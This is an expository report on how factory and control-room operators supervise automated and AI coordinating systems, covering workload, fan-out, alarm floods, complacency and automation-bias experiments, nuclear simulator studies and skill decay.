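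Software companies have more experience of this than factories. In *Human-in-the-Loop Runbook Improvement with Agentic Support Automation* (2026), eight engineers took weekly turns on call over eight weeks, with an AI agent active on every incident. The agent proposed changes to the runbook, the team's written instructions for dealing with faults, and the engineers reviewed them. The company expected its engineers to keep the runbook up to date but did not enforce this, and active incidents took priority. A control room would probably set the same priorities, and reviews would then pile up when there were the most changes to review.

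*When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) looks at teams whose AI tools produce more software than people can supervise by reading it. Its survey and five interviews cover both strict and loose rules on using AI. A manager of software engineers at an energy utility had clear guidelines, while an interface engineer at an industrial technology company had no explicit rules, though neither job involves commanding machinery.

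### An operator's shift, before and after

In an invented example, a factory hall has six milling machines, a paint booth, an oven and two transport robots. Under conventional control, the operator starts at 6:00 with a handover from the night shift, looks through the scheduler's job list and walks past the machines. At 9:40, a tool breaks in mill 2. The operator moves the urgent job to mill 3, sends a robot for the metal blanks, postpones a less urgent job and calls a technician. This takes about 20 minutes, and afterwards the operator knows why each job is where it is.

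With a coordinating system, the operator starts by telling it that two orders are urgent and that the oven settings must not change without approval. When the tool breaks, the system moves the job and sends the robot within a minute, and the screen shows "Order 12 moved to mill 3, delivery time unchanged."

The operator knows that a clamp on mill 3 has been slipping since yesterday. The system's description of the machine doesn't include this fault, so the operator has to notice the message, stop the job and enter the fault, or the system will choose mill 3 again. At 11:15, the system requests permission to heat the oven further to make up the lost time. To answer, the operator needs to know which parts are inside and how much heat their paint can stand. The two o'clock handover covers the machines, as before, but also the restriction on mill 3, any machine still under manual control and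 any unanswered requests.

When an AI system coordinates the machines, the operator makes fewer assignments and spends more time correcting the system's information and judging its requests. The work also becomes less even, with long quiet spells and sudden decisions. Sheridan's *Automation* lists an erratic mental workload among the ways automation can alienate workers, along with physical separation from the task and the loss of social contact and of control to central management.

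Automated loaders at an underground mine in Australia give some idea of how operators' work changes, although no AI agent coordinates them. In interviews, control-room operators said their tasks were almost the same as in manual operation, and they still reported loads and destinations by radio. Some ran one loader and others up to three. One operator found the mental workload about the same as before, while another found it higher because it was hard to concentrate after hours of monitoring. The operators could not see the road well enough to prevent tyre slip, so the mine fitted another camera. They also felt isolated from the crew underground, who worked a different shift. The interviews were few and covered a single site, so they are mainly useful for showing how much operators' experiences varied.

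Software that assigns work also changes what people have to explain. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the AI and automated decision systems they used. In healthcare the software acted as an assistant, and clinicians made the final decision. In finance it acted as an arbiter that approved or refused loans, and bank staff had to explain the result to customers. In management it directed people's work, for instance by drawing up shift schedules. Lee and colleagues describe a mismatch in which workers remain accountable for decisions that the software has made. The operator in the milling hall would face this mismatch if a production manager asked why an order was late and the reason was a reassignment the software had made at 9:41.

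Designers can prepare for such changes by learning how operators work now. For the *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), a team from Idaho National Laboratory interviewed 15 operators in the main control room of Fermilab, the American particle-physics laboratory. Most shared their screens to show what they did, and the team asked about their workflow and its frustrations. A similar interview in the milling hall might bring up the slipping clamp, or at least reveal that operators rely on memory for such things.

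### An engineer's change request

Suppose a customer of the same hall orders parts with a thicker coat of paint that needs 20 minutes in the oven instead of 12. A control engineer would normally change the oven program, adjust the timing of the robots and make sure that parts do not pile up at the oven door, then test the change and load it. Anyone can read the program to see how the hall will treat the new parts.

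With a coordinating system, engineers do much of this by describing what should happen. The goal might be that every thick-coated part spends at least 20 minutes at the specified temperature and that urgent orders still leave on time. The engineer also has to write permissions. For example, the agent may set the curing time between 10 and 25 minutes, needs an operator's approval to change the temperature, and cannot access the burner's safety functions. Conventional software should enforce these limits, because the model may fail to follow instructions in a prompt. If the engineer forgets that another product blisters after 15 minutes, the agent could cure it for up to 25 minutes and ruin a batch while staying within its permissions. A fixed program for that product would use its own set curing time.

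Testing therefore takes up a larger share of the job. The engineer needs to test ordinary orders as well as faults and exceptions such as a full oven, a stuck door sensor or a robot that reports a delivery it never made. Each case needs many repetitions because a language model's replies vary. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%, and it takes about 300 runs without a failure to lower that limit to 1%. The engineer also has to repeat the tests for each new version of the model, even if nothing in the hall has changed.

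Fares and Herbold (2026) found in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* that explaining a task to an agent is a skill of its own. In their study at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots, four engineers with 7 to 14 years of experience spent two days, eight weeks apart, on realistic tasks such as extending a program, finding faults and stacking batteries. On each day, they worked half the time with a coding agent and half without. On the first day, they finished 3 of 12 tasks within the time limit with the agent and 9 of 12 without it. On the second day, they finished 1 of 9 with the agent and 5 of 9 without it.

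The agent's first answers were often a good start, but the engineers then used it for every change, even to add or remove a comma. It kept rewriting large parts of the code until it had moved away from correct solutions. On the first day, the engineers complained mostly about the agent's errors. By the second day, the researchers had given it the robot manual and the task descriptions, and the most common problem was explaining the task to it. The engineers also pointed out that the agent had access only to the code, not to the real conditions around the robot. It did best on highly repetitive code for moving a robot between many positions.

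These results come from four people, one of whom missed the second day. The team leader who graded the solutions knew which ones involved the agent. Because customer data had to stay in the building, the company used an open-weight model on a single graphics processor, and stronger models would probably have done better. Only one task was completed with the agent on the second day, by the engineer with the most AI experience. The engineer with the most robotics experience completed none with it that day, so long experience with robots evidently did not make someone good at delegating to an agent.

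*SemaPLC* (2026) gives a much more favourable account. Its developers built a specialised agent for PLC code and used it on several internal projects, where project reports indicated that development time fell by an average of 45%. A typical custom project had taken about a person-month to program and debug. One engineer said that a job he had expected to need overtime took a day. The developers were reporting on their own product and did not make a side-by-side comparison, as Fares and Herbold did, so the 45% is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, a specialised agent with built-in checks could plausibly help where a general one did not.

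In both cases, the AI helped engineers write programs and did not coordinate machines. The studies are evidence of how well engineers can describe what they want, but much weaker evidence of whether they can foresee what an agent will do with a set of permissions once the plant is running.

### How many machines one person can supervise

Companies may hope that a coordinating system will let one operator look after more machines. Robotics researchers estimate the number with a formula called fan-out:

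fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs to get it going again. If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of help, the fan-out, or number of robots one person can handle, is 20 / 4 + 1 = 6. Each robot has a 24-minute cycle, and helping six robots for 4 minutes each takes up all 24 minutes of the person's time.

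The result is an upper limit, since it assumes that the robots never need help at the same time and that the operator never rests. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites studies in which performance fell markedly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. With a 70% cap on busy time, the operator could manage four of these robots.

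Machines may also have to wait for help because two need it at once or because the operator has not noticed a problem. Cummings and Mitchell add this waiting time to the interaction time in the formula. If a robot waits 4 minutes on average before help begins, fan-out drops to 20 / (4 + 4) + 1 = 3.5. In their simulation of military drones, including such waits cut the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, mainly because of problems the operator had not noticed. The predicted number still fell by 36% when the drones acted unless the operator objected, which should have shortened the queue.

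Neglect time also depends partly on the operator. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, noted that users who do not trust a robot will intervene much sooner. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, separate how long a robot can work alone from how long the person believes it can. In their study, the two most common fan-out models both overestimated how many robots people could handle. The overestimate is larger when the person's belief is further from the robot's real ability. An operator who checks the robots that can work alone for 20 minutes every 10 minutes manages three or four of them instead of six.

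Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down raises its neglect time, because it then takes longer to reach the next problem. A higher fan-out therefore doesn't prove that a plant is more productive. The machines in the milling hall also depend on one another, so if the oven stops, the paint booth soon needs attention too, however well it works by itself.

### When everything stops at once

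Averages can hide the hardest part of the job. Suppose an operator supervises 30 machines, each of which needs ten minutes of help every ten hours. Together they need 300 minutes of help in ten hours, which is half the operator's time. By the formula, one person could supervise 60 such machines. But even with 30, if the machines stop at random and independently of each other, a standard queueing calculation gives an average wait for help of about five minutes.

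If a network switch fails and all 30 machines stop at once, each needing ten minutes of attention, the operator suddenly has five hours of work. The last machine waits 4 hours and 50 minutes before work on it starts, and the average wait is almost two and a half hours. A failure like this once a month barely changes the operator's average workload.

A coordinating system could let one operator handle more machines on average but create more work when many machines fail at once. If it resolves nine out of ten stops by itself, and the remaining, harder ones take the operator 30 minutes each, fan-out rises from 60 machines to 200. But if a shared fault leaves all 30 machines needing that kind of help, it creates 15 hours of work instead of five. The machines would also all depend on the coordinating system, so its own failure could be the shared fault. On the other hand, it might find a way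 around some faults before anything stops, as the orchestrator did with the dead conveyor.

Shared faults occur in real fleets. *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*, from Western Australia's workplace safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, describes the failure of a single trailer that provided wireless coverage for driverless haul trucks. Two trucks stopped, as they should when they lose communications, and operators went out to recover them by hand. As the operators tried to board, both trucks unexpectedly drove forward. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows that recovery can itself be dangerous, and an estimate of ten minutes per machine may leave little room to do it safely. Some fleets are far larger. The Roy Hill iron ore mine finished converting all 78 of its haul trucks to driverless operation in late 2025, according to the trade magazine MINE.

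A shared fault also produces a burst of alarms. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to HSE's investigation. That is one every two to three seconds, too fast to read them all, let alone work out which mattered. HSE usually assumes that an operator mishandles one alarm in ten, but the rate would be much higher under such conditions.

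Engineers try to prevent alarm floods through alarm rationalisation, which means removing alarms that require no action and ranking the rest. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested this and other aids in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. It divided 92 participants into four equal groups with different levels of support, which included rationalised alarms, on-screen procedures and AI assistance. Most participants were chemical engineering students and their average age was 25, so the results apply better to newcomers than to veterans.

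In the milling hall, a coordinating system could add to the flood of alarms by announcing every reassignment, or reduce it by grouping alarms under their probable cause. "Network switch failed, 30 machines stopped" is far easier to act on than 30 separate messages. But if the system identifies the wrong cause, the operator will go to the wrong place first, and the alarms that would have helped find the right one will no longer be on the main screen.

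## Whether people notice when the system is wrong

An operator who receives a wrong diagnosis can still recover by noticing that it doesn't fit the readings. Companies count on this when they keep a person in the control room to spot errors and take over. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation makes both jobs harder, writing about process plants with some examples from aircraft cockpits. The two claims need separate tests, because people might monitor well and still take over badly, or the reverse.

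### Bainbridge's argument

The argument begins with designers who consider operators unreliable and so automate as much as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and they leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks can be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to what a person needs in order to do them. Operators usually still have to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call somebody more experienced.

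Bainbridge argues that people are poor monitors. She cites Mackworth's studies of vigilance (the ability to keep watching for something rare), which found that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

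Even an attentive operator cannot check each decision as it happens, because a computer can weigh more factors than a person can, and faster. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". If the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough for the job, it is hard to see why human judgement should decide whether to accept the computer's results.

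Taking over from an automated system depends on manual skill, which fades without practice, and on knowledge of how the process behaves, which people acquire by controlling it and recall easily only if they use it often. It also depends on an up-to-date picture of the state of the process. This picture contains fewer raw readings than predictions and plans, such as that a tank will be full in ten minutes unless somebody opens the outlet. Operators of manually controlled plants might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build it up, but an operator who has to take over suddenly must act without it.

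When an operator has to take over, something is probably wrong with the process. Controlling it then requires unusual actions, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than on an average day. An operator who is out of practice may over-correct and make the process swing, and it is then difficult to tell whether the fault or the corrections are causing the swings.

Bainbridge drew on other people's studies and on examples, not on an experiment that tested the whole chain. Bainbridge also notes that the argument applies less where alarms are frequent, because operators there get plenty of experience as part of their normal work. The problem is therefore worst with systems that rarely fail. Operators do not always rely too much on automation. At one plant Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present during the night shift because the operators otherwise switched the process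 to manual.

A coordinating system changes the monitoring problem. Bainbridge had in mind decisions that a designer could specify completely, but a person reviewing a language-model agent's choice may have no rule to check it against, even with unlimited time. People can still judge some of the agent's choices well. The operator who knows about the slipping clamp on mill 3 is better placed than the agent to decide whether mill 3 should get the job.

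### Complacency, automation bias and being out of the loop

Over-reliance takes several forms, which researchers measure in different ways. One is complacency, which means checking an automated system too seldom because one assumes it is working. The term has never had a very exact definition. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes a NASA manual for classifying aviation incidents, which refers to an "unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In the milling hall, an operator who has seen hundreds of sensible reassignments might stop opening the screen with the raw readings from the mills, which does no harm until the system makes a bad reassignment.

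Automation bias means relying on the system's output instead of checking the other information available. It can lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. Suppose a robot reports a delivery it never made and no alarm sounds. The operator lets the empty oven run, although a camera shows the parts still at the paint booth. In an error of commission, the person acts on wrong advice. An operator would make this error by approving the Stuttgart agent's request to reverse the blocked conveyor when the procedure on the same screen required calling the supervisor.

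At Texas City, the second high-level alarm stayed silent and the crew kept pumping. This resembles an error of omission, but bias implies that the person neglected better information, and this crew's instruments provided little of it.

A person who has lost track of what the process is doing is out of the loop, and cannot take over quickly even after noticing a fault. Bainbridge described how automatic control can cause this by camouflaging a failure. If a valve on a distillation column slowly leaks, the level controller may compensate by closing the valve a little further each hour. The level stays at the set point until the valve can close no further, and the operator suddenly has to deal with a fault that took hours to develop. The operator may have checked the level every five minutes and seen the correct number each time, so complacency need not be the cause.

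### An experiment with four gauges

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments on complacency in which 40 people used a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. A 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues describes what appears to be the first experiment in detail. Its 24 participants used a joystick to keep a target centred and switched pumps to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while software monitored four gauges for them.

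When a pointer drifted from the centre, the software normally showed a red warning light and corrected the fault within four seconds. Sometimes it missed the fault and a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant then had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The researchers had told participants that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For half of the participants, the software caught the same number in every block, 14 for some people and 9 for others. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next.

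The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. From then on, people with the alternating software caught far more of the faults it missed, and after the fourth block they caught more than 80%. People with the constant software continued to catch few. Surprisingly, those who had to catch seven faults every ten minutes did no better than those who had to catch two. The researchers had predicted a difference between constant and alternating software because they thought unchanging behaviour encourages people to form an opinion of a machine early and stop revising it. When they switched the automatic monitoring off for the last 20 minutes, the group with the constant software improved but never caught up.

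In the other experiment, people had only the gauges to monitor, and they were very efficient at detecting the faults that the software missed, whether or not its reliability varied. Evidently they could see the faults, and had missed them in the first experiment because they were attending to the joystick and the pumps. Bainbridge's explanation, that nobody can watch an uneventful display for long, therefore covers only part of the problem. But the experiment was not a good test of it, because the sessions lasted 30 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge thought people could stay attentive, and plenty was happening on the gauges.

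The participants were also not professional operators and had practised for only ten minutes. Conditions are very different in a plant where the software misses something once a month. Parasuraman and colleagues suspected that complacency could limit performance even if the automation were 99% to 100% reliable, but they did not test this.

Whether a coordinating system's varying reliability keeps operators alert could depend on how often exceptions occur. In Stuttgart, GPT-4o's wrong commands all came in exceptional situations. An operator who often saw such situations would learn to distrust the system when they arose. If they were rare, the operator would see weeks of perfect performance, like the participants whose software never changed.

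The 1992 report also describes an experiment in which people handed over one of three tasks to software for ten minutes and then took it back. The software occasionally made small errors, and the researchers asked afterwards which ones people had noticed. Participants reported 50% of the errors in tracking the target, 40% in watching the gauges and only 25% in managing the fuel. Managing the fuel, which meant moving it among several tanks with pumps that worked at different rates and sometimes stopped, is the closest of the three tasks to coordinating machines. Each figure comes from six people, who had to remember the errors until they were asked. The same people showed no lasting loss of performance when they took the task back.

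### The lumberjack effect

Longer or more complete automation may have different effects. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris automated a navigation task with an expert system, software that applies rules taken from specialists, and then made the system fail. They measured situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. After the failure, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

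Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing of information. Someone who works out a route remembers more about it than someone who reads it off a screen. If this is right, a control room operator who has to choose between two plans would probably stay more involved than one who clicks "yes" 200 times a shift.

In a 2014 meta-analysis, Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues looked for the same pattern across 18 studies. Every study compared different degrees of automation and measured how well people did the automated task. Each also measured how well people did when the automation unexpectedly failed, their situation awareness before the failure, or both. A system's degree of automation depends on its level on the ten-level scale and on which of the four functions it automates, with later functions counting for more.

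With more automation, people performed better and had less work as long as everything functioned. When the automation failed, they had lower situation awareness and performed worse than people with less automation. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe this trade-off with the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall. A coordinating system that both chooses and carries out actions is highly automated, so the lumberjack model predicts that its operators will perform well in routine work and badly when they have to take over.

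Wickens and colleagues concede that hardly any of the studies they collected for the meta-analysis in 2013 had tested real operators in complex settings. The meta-analysis could therefore show that the trade-off occurs in laboratories, but not how strong it is in a control room.

### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear power plant. The crews worked through procedures for the pressure-relief system, manually in one condition and with increasing help from a computerised procedure system in three others. During the scenarios, a relief valve failed to close.

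The lumberjack model predicts that crews with more automation will have less work, lower situation awareness and more trouble handling the failure. In the experiment, situation awareness instead rose with the degree of automation. Automation showed no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled the failure.

This was one of four simulator studies that Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had re-examined for a conference talk. In a French simulator, automated procedures made routine work more efficient, as the model predicts, but did not affect participants' performance during failures, their awareness or their workload. The participants, apparently mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures, so the result may have little bearing on crews.

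An exploratory study from 2009 tested the automation that comes closest to a coordinating system. It took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power by itself, and operators helped when something failed. They had never worked with anything like it. The researchers expected this arrangement to put people out of the loop. They searched the performance data for signs of this, and process experts watching the crews pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. They found 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operators were in the loop. After experts reviewed the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected drop in performance had not occurred.

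The study also varied the staffing, the displays and the difficulty of the scenarios, so it was not a controlled comparison. But it is evidence against a simple version of Bainbridge's argument, that anyone who hands over a whole plant to automation soon becomes unable to help.

### Why the results differ

Wickens and colleagues object that the crews' experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, because a valve stuck while the procedure system kept working. A system that helps people manage plant faults might well make them better at it. In a proper test, the procedure system would have become unavailable, suggested a wrong step or failed to report a critical condition.

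*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that such a narrow definition of failure limits what the models can explain, and reviews three aviation events that don't fit it. In some accidents, automation works as designed but receives false data from a broken sensor. Something similar happened in the Siemens simulation when a module reported success but inserted nothing. The orchestrator was working, but a machine under it had failed. When the orchestrator got stuck in its loop, its own decisions were at fault. The nuclear results are relevant to the broken module, and the laboratory results to the looping orchestrator. An operator looking at a stalled order would not know at first which of the two had happened.

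The measure of awareness is also disputed. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various process parameters had been. Wickens and colleagues point out that someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that the measure responded to differences between scenarios and had worked well in another experiment. The objection is still persuasive, because an operator who takes over needs to know whether the valve is open. The reported rise in awareness is therefore weak evidence, while the result for failure performance is more direct evidence.

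Only eight crews took part. By a standard calculation, comparing two conditions across eight crews gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The study could easily have missed a smaller but dangerous effect. However, a later analysis with data from two more scenarios had far more statistical power and also showed no effect on response time or task performance.

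The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack model. With more automation, they reported more of the difficulties of being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight. The ratings may have been an early sign of trouble that the crews could still compensate for, or only a reaction to an unfamiliar system. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not test both halves of the trade-off.

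The people and their working conditions also differed. A licensed crew knows the plant well enough to work out again what the process is doing, and its members can cover for one another. Parasuraman's participants had ten minutes of practice and worked alone, as the operator in the milling hall does. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, uses both kinds of evidence: controlled experiments on licensed operators, records of training scenarios, and studies of novices and formerly licensed operators.

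More automation can also free people to think. Bainbridge cites a study by Johannsen and Rouse in which pilots planned less deeply under autopilot when the conditions around the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, probably because the autopilot gave them time to think about other things. In a study by Ephrath and Young, manual control gave better results for a single control loop, while the autopilot gave better results in a complex cockpit simulator.

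Jamieson and Skraaning have a more basic doubt about whether "degree of automation" means anything definite in real work. For a simulator study in 1998, experts had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce the classification by counting how many automatic devices were active in each scenario, for how long, and how often people had to replace them. They could get almost any ranking of the scenarios, depending on the formula they used.

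Finally, an experiment can surprise each participant only once, because people who have seen one failure expect another. Most studies, including the one with the nuclear crews, present several failures. If about half of operators miss a first failure, researchers need to test roughly 96 operators to estimate that share to within ten percentage points, and it is hard to get that many licensed operators into a simulator for one failure each.

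People tend to miss an automated system's errors when it behaves consistently and they have other work to do, which supports Bainbridge's monitoring premise under those conditions. But trained crews can stay aware of a highly automated plant, at least during a simulator session. Neither group of experiments involved an AI agent that assigned work to machines, and none followed people through months of normal production.

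### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Part of the difficulty is that errors are rare, which would affect even a perfectly attentive operator. Suppose the coordinating system in the milling hall makes 200 decisions a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong, so that an error occurs every five shifts on average. If each check takes a minute, an operator who checks every decision spends almost 17 hours on checks for each error found.

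The company might therefore add software that flags suspicious decisions. Suppose it flags 95% of the wrong decisions, but also 5% of the correct ones. Over 50 shifts, or 10,000 decisions, the averages are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 499.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,990 |
| Total | 509 | 9,491 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged decision is wrong is 9.5 / 509, or just under 2%. The software is good by most standards, but correct decisions so outnumber wrong ones that almost all of its flags are false. The operator sees about ten flags a shift. Someone who dismisses all of them without looking is right 98% of the time, and on most days will dismiss no real errors, so the habit will seem sensible.

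Engineers can make the software less sensitive. If it flags only 0.5% of correct decisions and 70% of wrong ones, the operator gets about one flag a shift. One flag in eight then marks a real error, which makes flags much easier to take seriously. But three in ten errors now pass unflagged, whereas before only one error did so in every 100 shifts. The better setting depends on how serious an error would be. A company might accept the missed errors for robot routes but not for oven temperatures.

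If the coordinating system is more reliable, an even smaller share of the flags are correct. When it errs once in 10,000 decisions, only about one flag in 530 from the original flagging software points to a real error. This illustrates Bainbridge's point that the problem is worst with the most successful systems.

A more reliable system can be safer even when its operator is complacent. Over 100,000 decisions, a system with an error rate of one in 1,000 makes 100 errors. If the operator catches 60, 40 get through. At one in 10,000, the system makes ten errors, and even if a complacent operator catches just two, only eight get through. If the operator caught none, all ten would get through, which would be worse than before only if the operator had previously caught more than 90 of the 100.

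This calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which they may not be. Improvements to a system tend to remove the common, familiar errors first. The remaining errors could be stranger and harder to correct, and the operator would have had less experience of dealing with errors of any kind. A company that wants to know whether greater reliability has made its plant safer has to consider how much harm undetected errors cause as well as how many there are.

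Complacency is also harder to identify when failures are rare. An operator who gives little attention to something that fails once in two years may be using that attention well. Operators are complacent when they check too rarely given the damage an error could do, or when they keep the same checks after conditions change, such as after the vendor installs a new version of the model.

### Explanations and displays

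Designers hope that people will catch more errors if the system explains itself. In a common three-layer scheme, the system shows what it is trying to do, then why it chose this action, then what it expects to happen and how certain it is. When it reassigns order 12, the screen might show that the order must leave by 15:00, that mill 3 is free and has no known faults, and that the work should be finished at 14:20.

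This explanation would help the operator who knows about the clamp, because the operator can recognise that "no known faults" is false. Without the explanation, the operator sees only that the job has moved. In experiments with simulated uncrewed vehicles, such explanations have often helped people understand automated advice and use it better. In many of those experiments, the advice was wrong because the software did not take into account a change, such as in the weather or the commander's intentions. The participants could find out about the change themselves, so they could check the explanation against it.

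An explanation is much less useful when the operator has no separate source of information. In the Siemens simulation, an agent that relied on the false report from the dead conveyor segment could explain its next step clearly and logically, but the whole explanation would depend on that report. At Texas City, an explanation based on the level indicator would have described the tower as emptying. Operators can check the agent's account against a raw reading only if the reading comes from a different sensor, which is also why HSE wants a trip to have its own level gauge.

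Explanations also take time to read. Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. Two hundred explanations a shift could have a similar effect, or the operator could stop reading them.

Bainbridge had a stricter requirement for any system whose decisions a person must check in detail. The computer should use methods and criteria that the operator can understand, and work at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement starts. A coordinating system might meet the speed requirement by revising its plan every ten minutes instead of continuously. Making the methods and criteria understandable is harder with a language model,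 because the reasons it gives may not accurately describe how it reached the decision.

Better displays also have limits. Showing the target value beside the actual one makes a deviation easy to see, but the operator will not look at the screen if the control system almost never fails. A computer that can calculate the right value could also compare the two and sound an alarm. Bainbridge also warned that a display ideal for normal operation can hide the start of abnormal operation. In the milling hall, a list of orders sorted by delivery time would suit most shifts, but it would not show that the system had avoided the same robot six times that day.

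A display might even be too easy to read. People remember information better if they have had to think about its meaning, so Bainbridge wondered how much operators would learn about a process from a screen that didn't require this. This was speculation, but it fits Endsley and Kiris's later conclusion about passive processing. An operator who reads that a network switch has failed learns less about how the machines depend on the network than one who has traced the fault. This becomes a problem if the system later gives the wrong cause and the operator has never had to find one.

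Bainbridge also thought that automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse, because gradual decline is hard to notice. A coordinating system that works well can hide a fault by working around it. When the Siemens orchestrator routed orders around the failed conveyor segment, an operator who looked only at finished orders would have seen nothing wrong, although the factory had lost its spare route and a second fault could have stopped it. A permanent line on the screen reading "Segment 4 out of use since 10:15" would have made that loss visible.

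## How people lose skills they no longer use

An operator who sees on the screen that a conveyor segment has failed may still have to reroute the parts quickly by hand. If the coordinating system has done this work for a year, the operator may no longer know how to do it.

People can lack a skill because they lost it or because they never learned it. Skill decay is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. Someone who ran a distillation column by hand for ten years and then watched software run it for five may have lost part of that ability. A colleague hired last year, after the software took over, never learned to run the column by hand. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* takes its title from a new word for this second problem, in which a novice never becomes good at the work.

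In an emergency, an experienced operator who is out of practice might make the same mistakes as a newcomer. But people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, so the experienced operator may need a few days of practice and the newcomer a full course. A plant can also lose a skill completely as experienced staff retire, even if none of them have forgotten it.

To show that a skill has decayed, researchers have to test people before they stop practising and again later. Showing that automation prevents people from learning a skill requires a comparison of novices who learn with automation and without it. Studies of experienced workers often lack the earlier test, so it is hard to say how skilled the workers were to begin with.

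### What fades first

If software has run a column for a year and then shuts down, the operator needs manual skill to bring the process back to its targets, for example by opening the outlet valve by the right amount. Diagnosis, which means working out from the readings what has gone wrong, is a separate ability. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process, such as how full the tanks are and which valve has been sticking.

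Knowledge of the process's current state goes out of date fastest, often within minutes. Practice cannot preserve it because it is information, so even an excellent operator lacks it after a holiday. This is why the operators Bainbridge describes came in before their shift. People who control a process by hand pick up this knowledge as they work, but people who watch software control it have to make a separate effort to stay informed.

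Manual skill and diagnosis fade over months at different rates, and the best evidence of this comes from airline pilots. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls surprisingly well if they had learned these skills thoroughly. They were significantly worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of completed steps, doing mental calculations and recognising abnormal situations. This is likely because the aircraft responds at once to a hand movement, so a pilot who is out of practice can correct the movement, whereas nothing prompts a pilot who has forgotten the next step of a procedure.

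Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, looked for the same pattern in pilots who flew regularly but let automation do much of the work. Sixteen airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with various automatic systems switched off. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows the pilot which way to steer, turned off. The group still flew reasonably well by hand. As they approached the airport area, the pilots strayed from 15% of their assigned speeds without either aid and 8% under autopilot, a difference that was not statistically significant.

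The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. None of them practised this, although all had learned it thoroughly. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but four did not set the final approach course, three descended below the permitted minimum, and six flew the wrong heading after breaking off the landing. Only one of the 16 pilots made none of the errors the researchers counted. Most of the serious errors happened when pilots did not check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

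To test how well pilots diagnosed faults, the researchers secretly disabled the cockpit's failure warnings and introduced false readings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, as the operator of an automated plant is supposed to do. But only 11 checked the other altimeters, and 12 followed the faulty one and left their assigned altitude.

The study by Casner and colleagues had no comparison group, and nobody had tested the pilots before they began using automation, so it is better evidence of weak skills than of skill loss. Pilots who said they practised interpreting puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. They also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts wandered from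 the flight more often also made more navigation errors, and this accounted for about 30% of the variation in those errors between pilots. Following the automation closely may preserve skill, or easily distracted people may make more errors regardless.

The finding that pilots retain their hand-flying skills may not reassure plant operators much, because much of the "manual" control of a chemical process is mental work. Moving a valve from a console takes no dexterity. The hard part is knowing how far to move it, how long the temperature will take to respond and what the pressure will do in the meantime. Those skills would probably fade, as pilots' navigation skills do.

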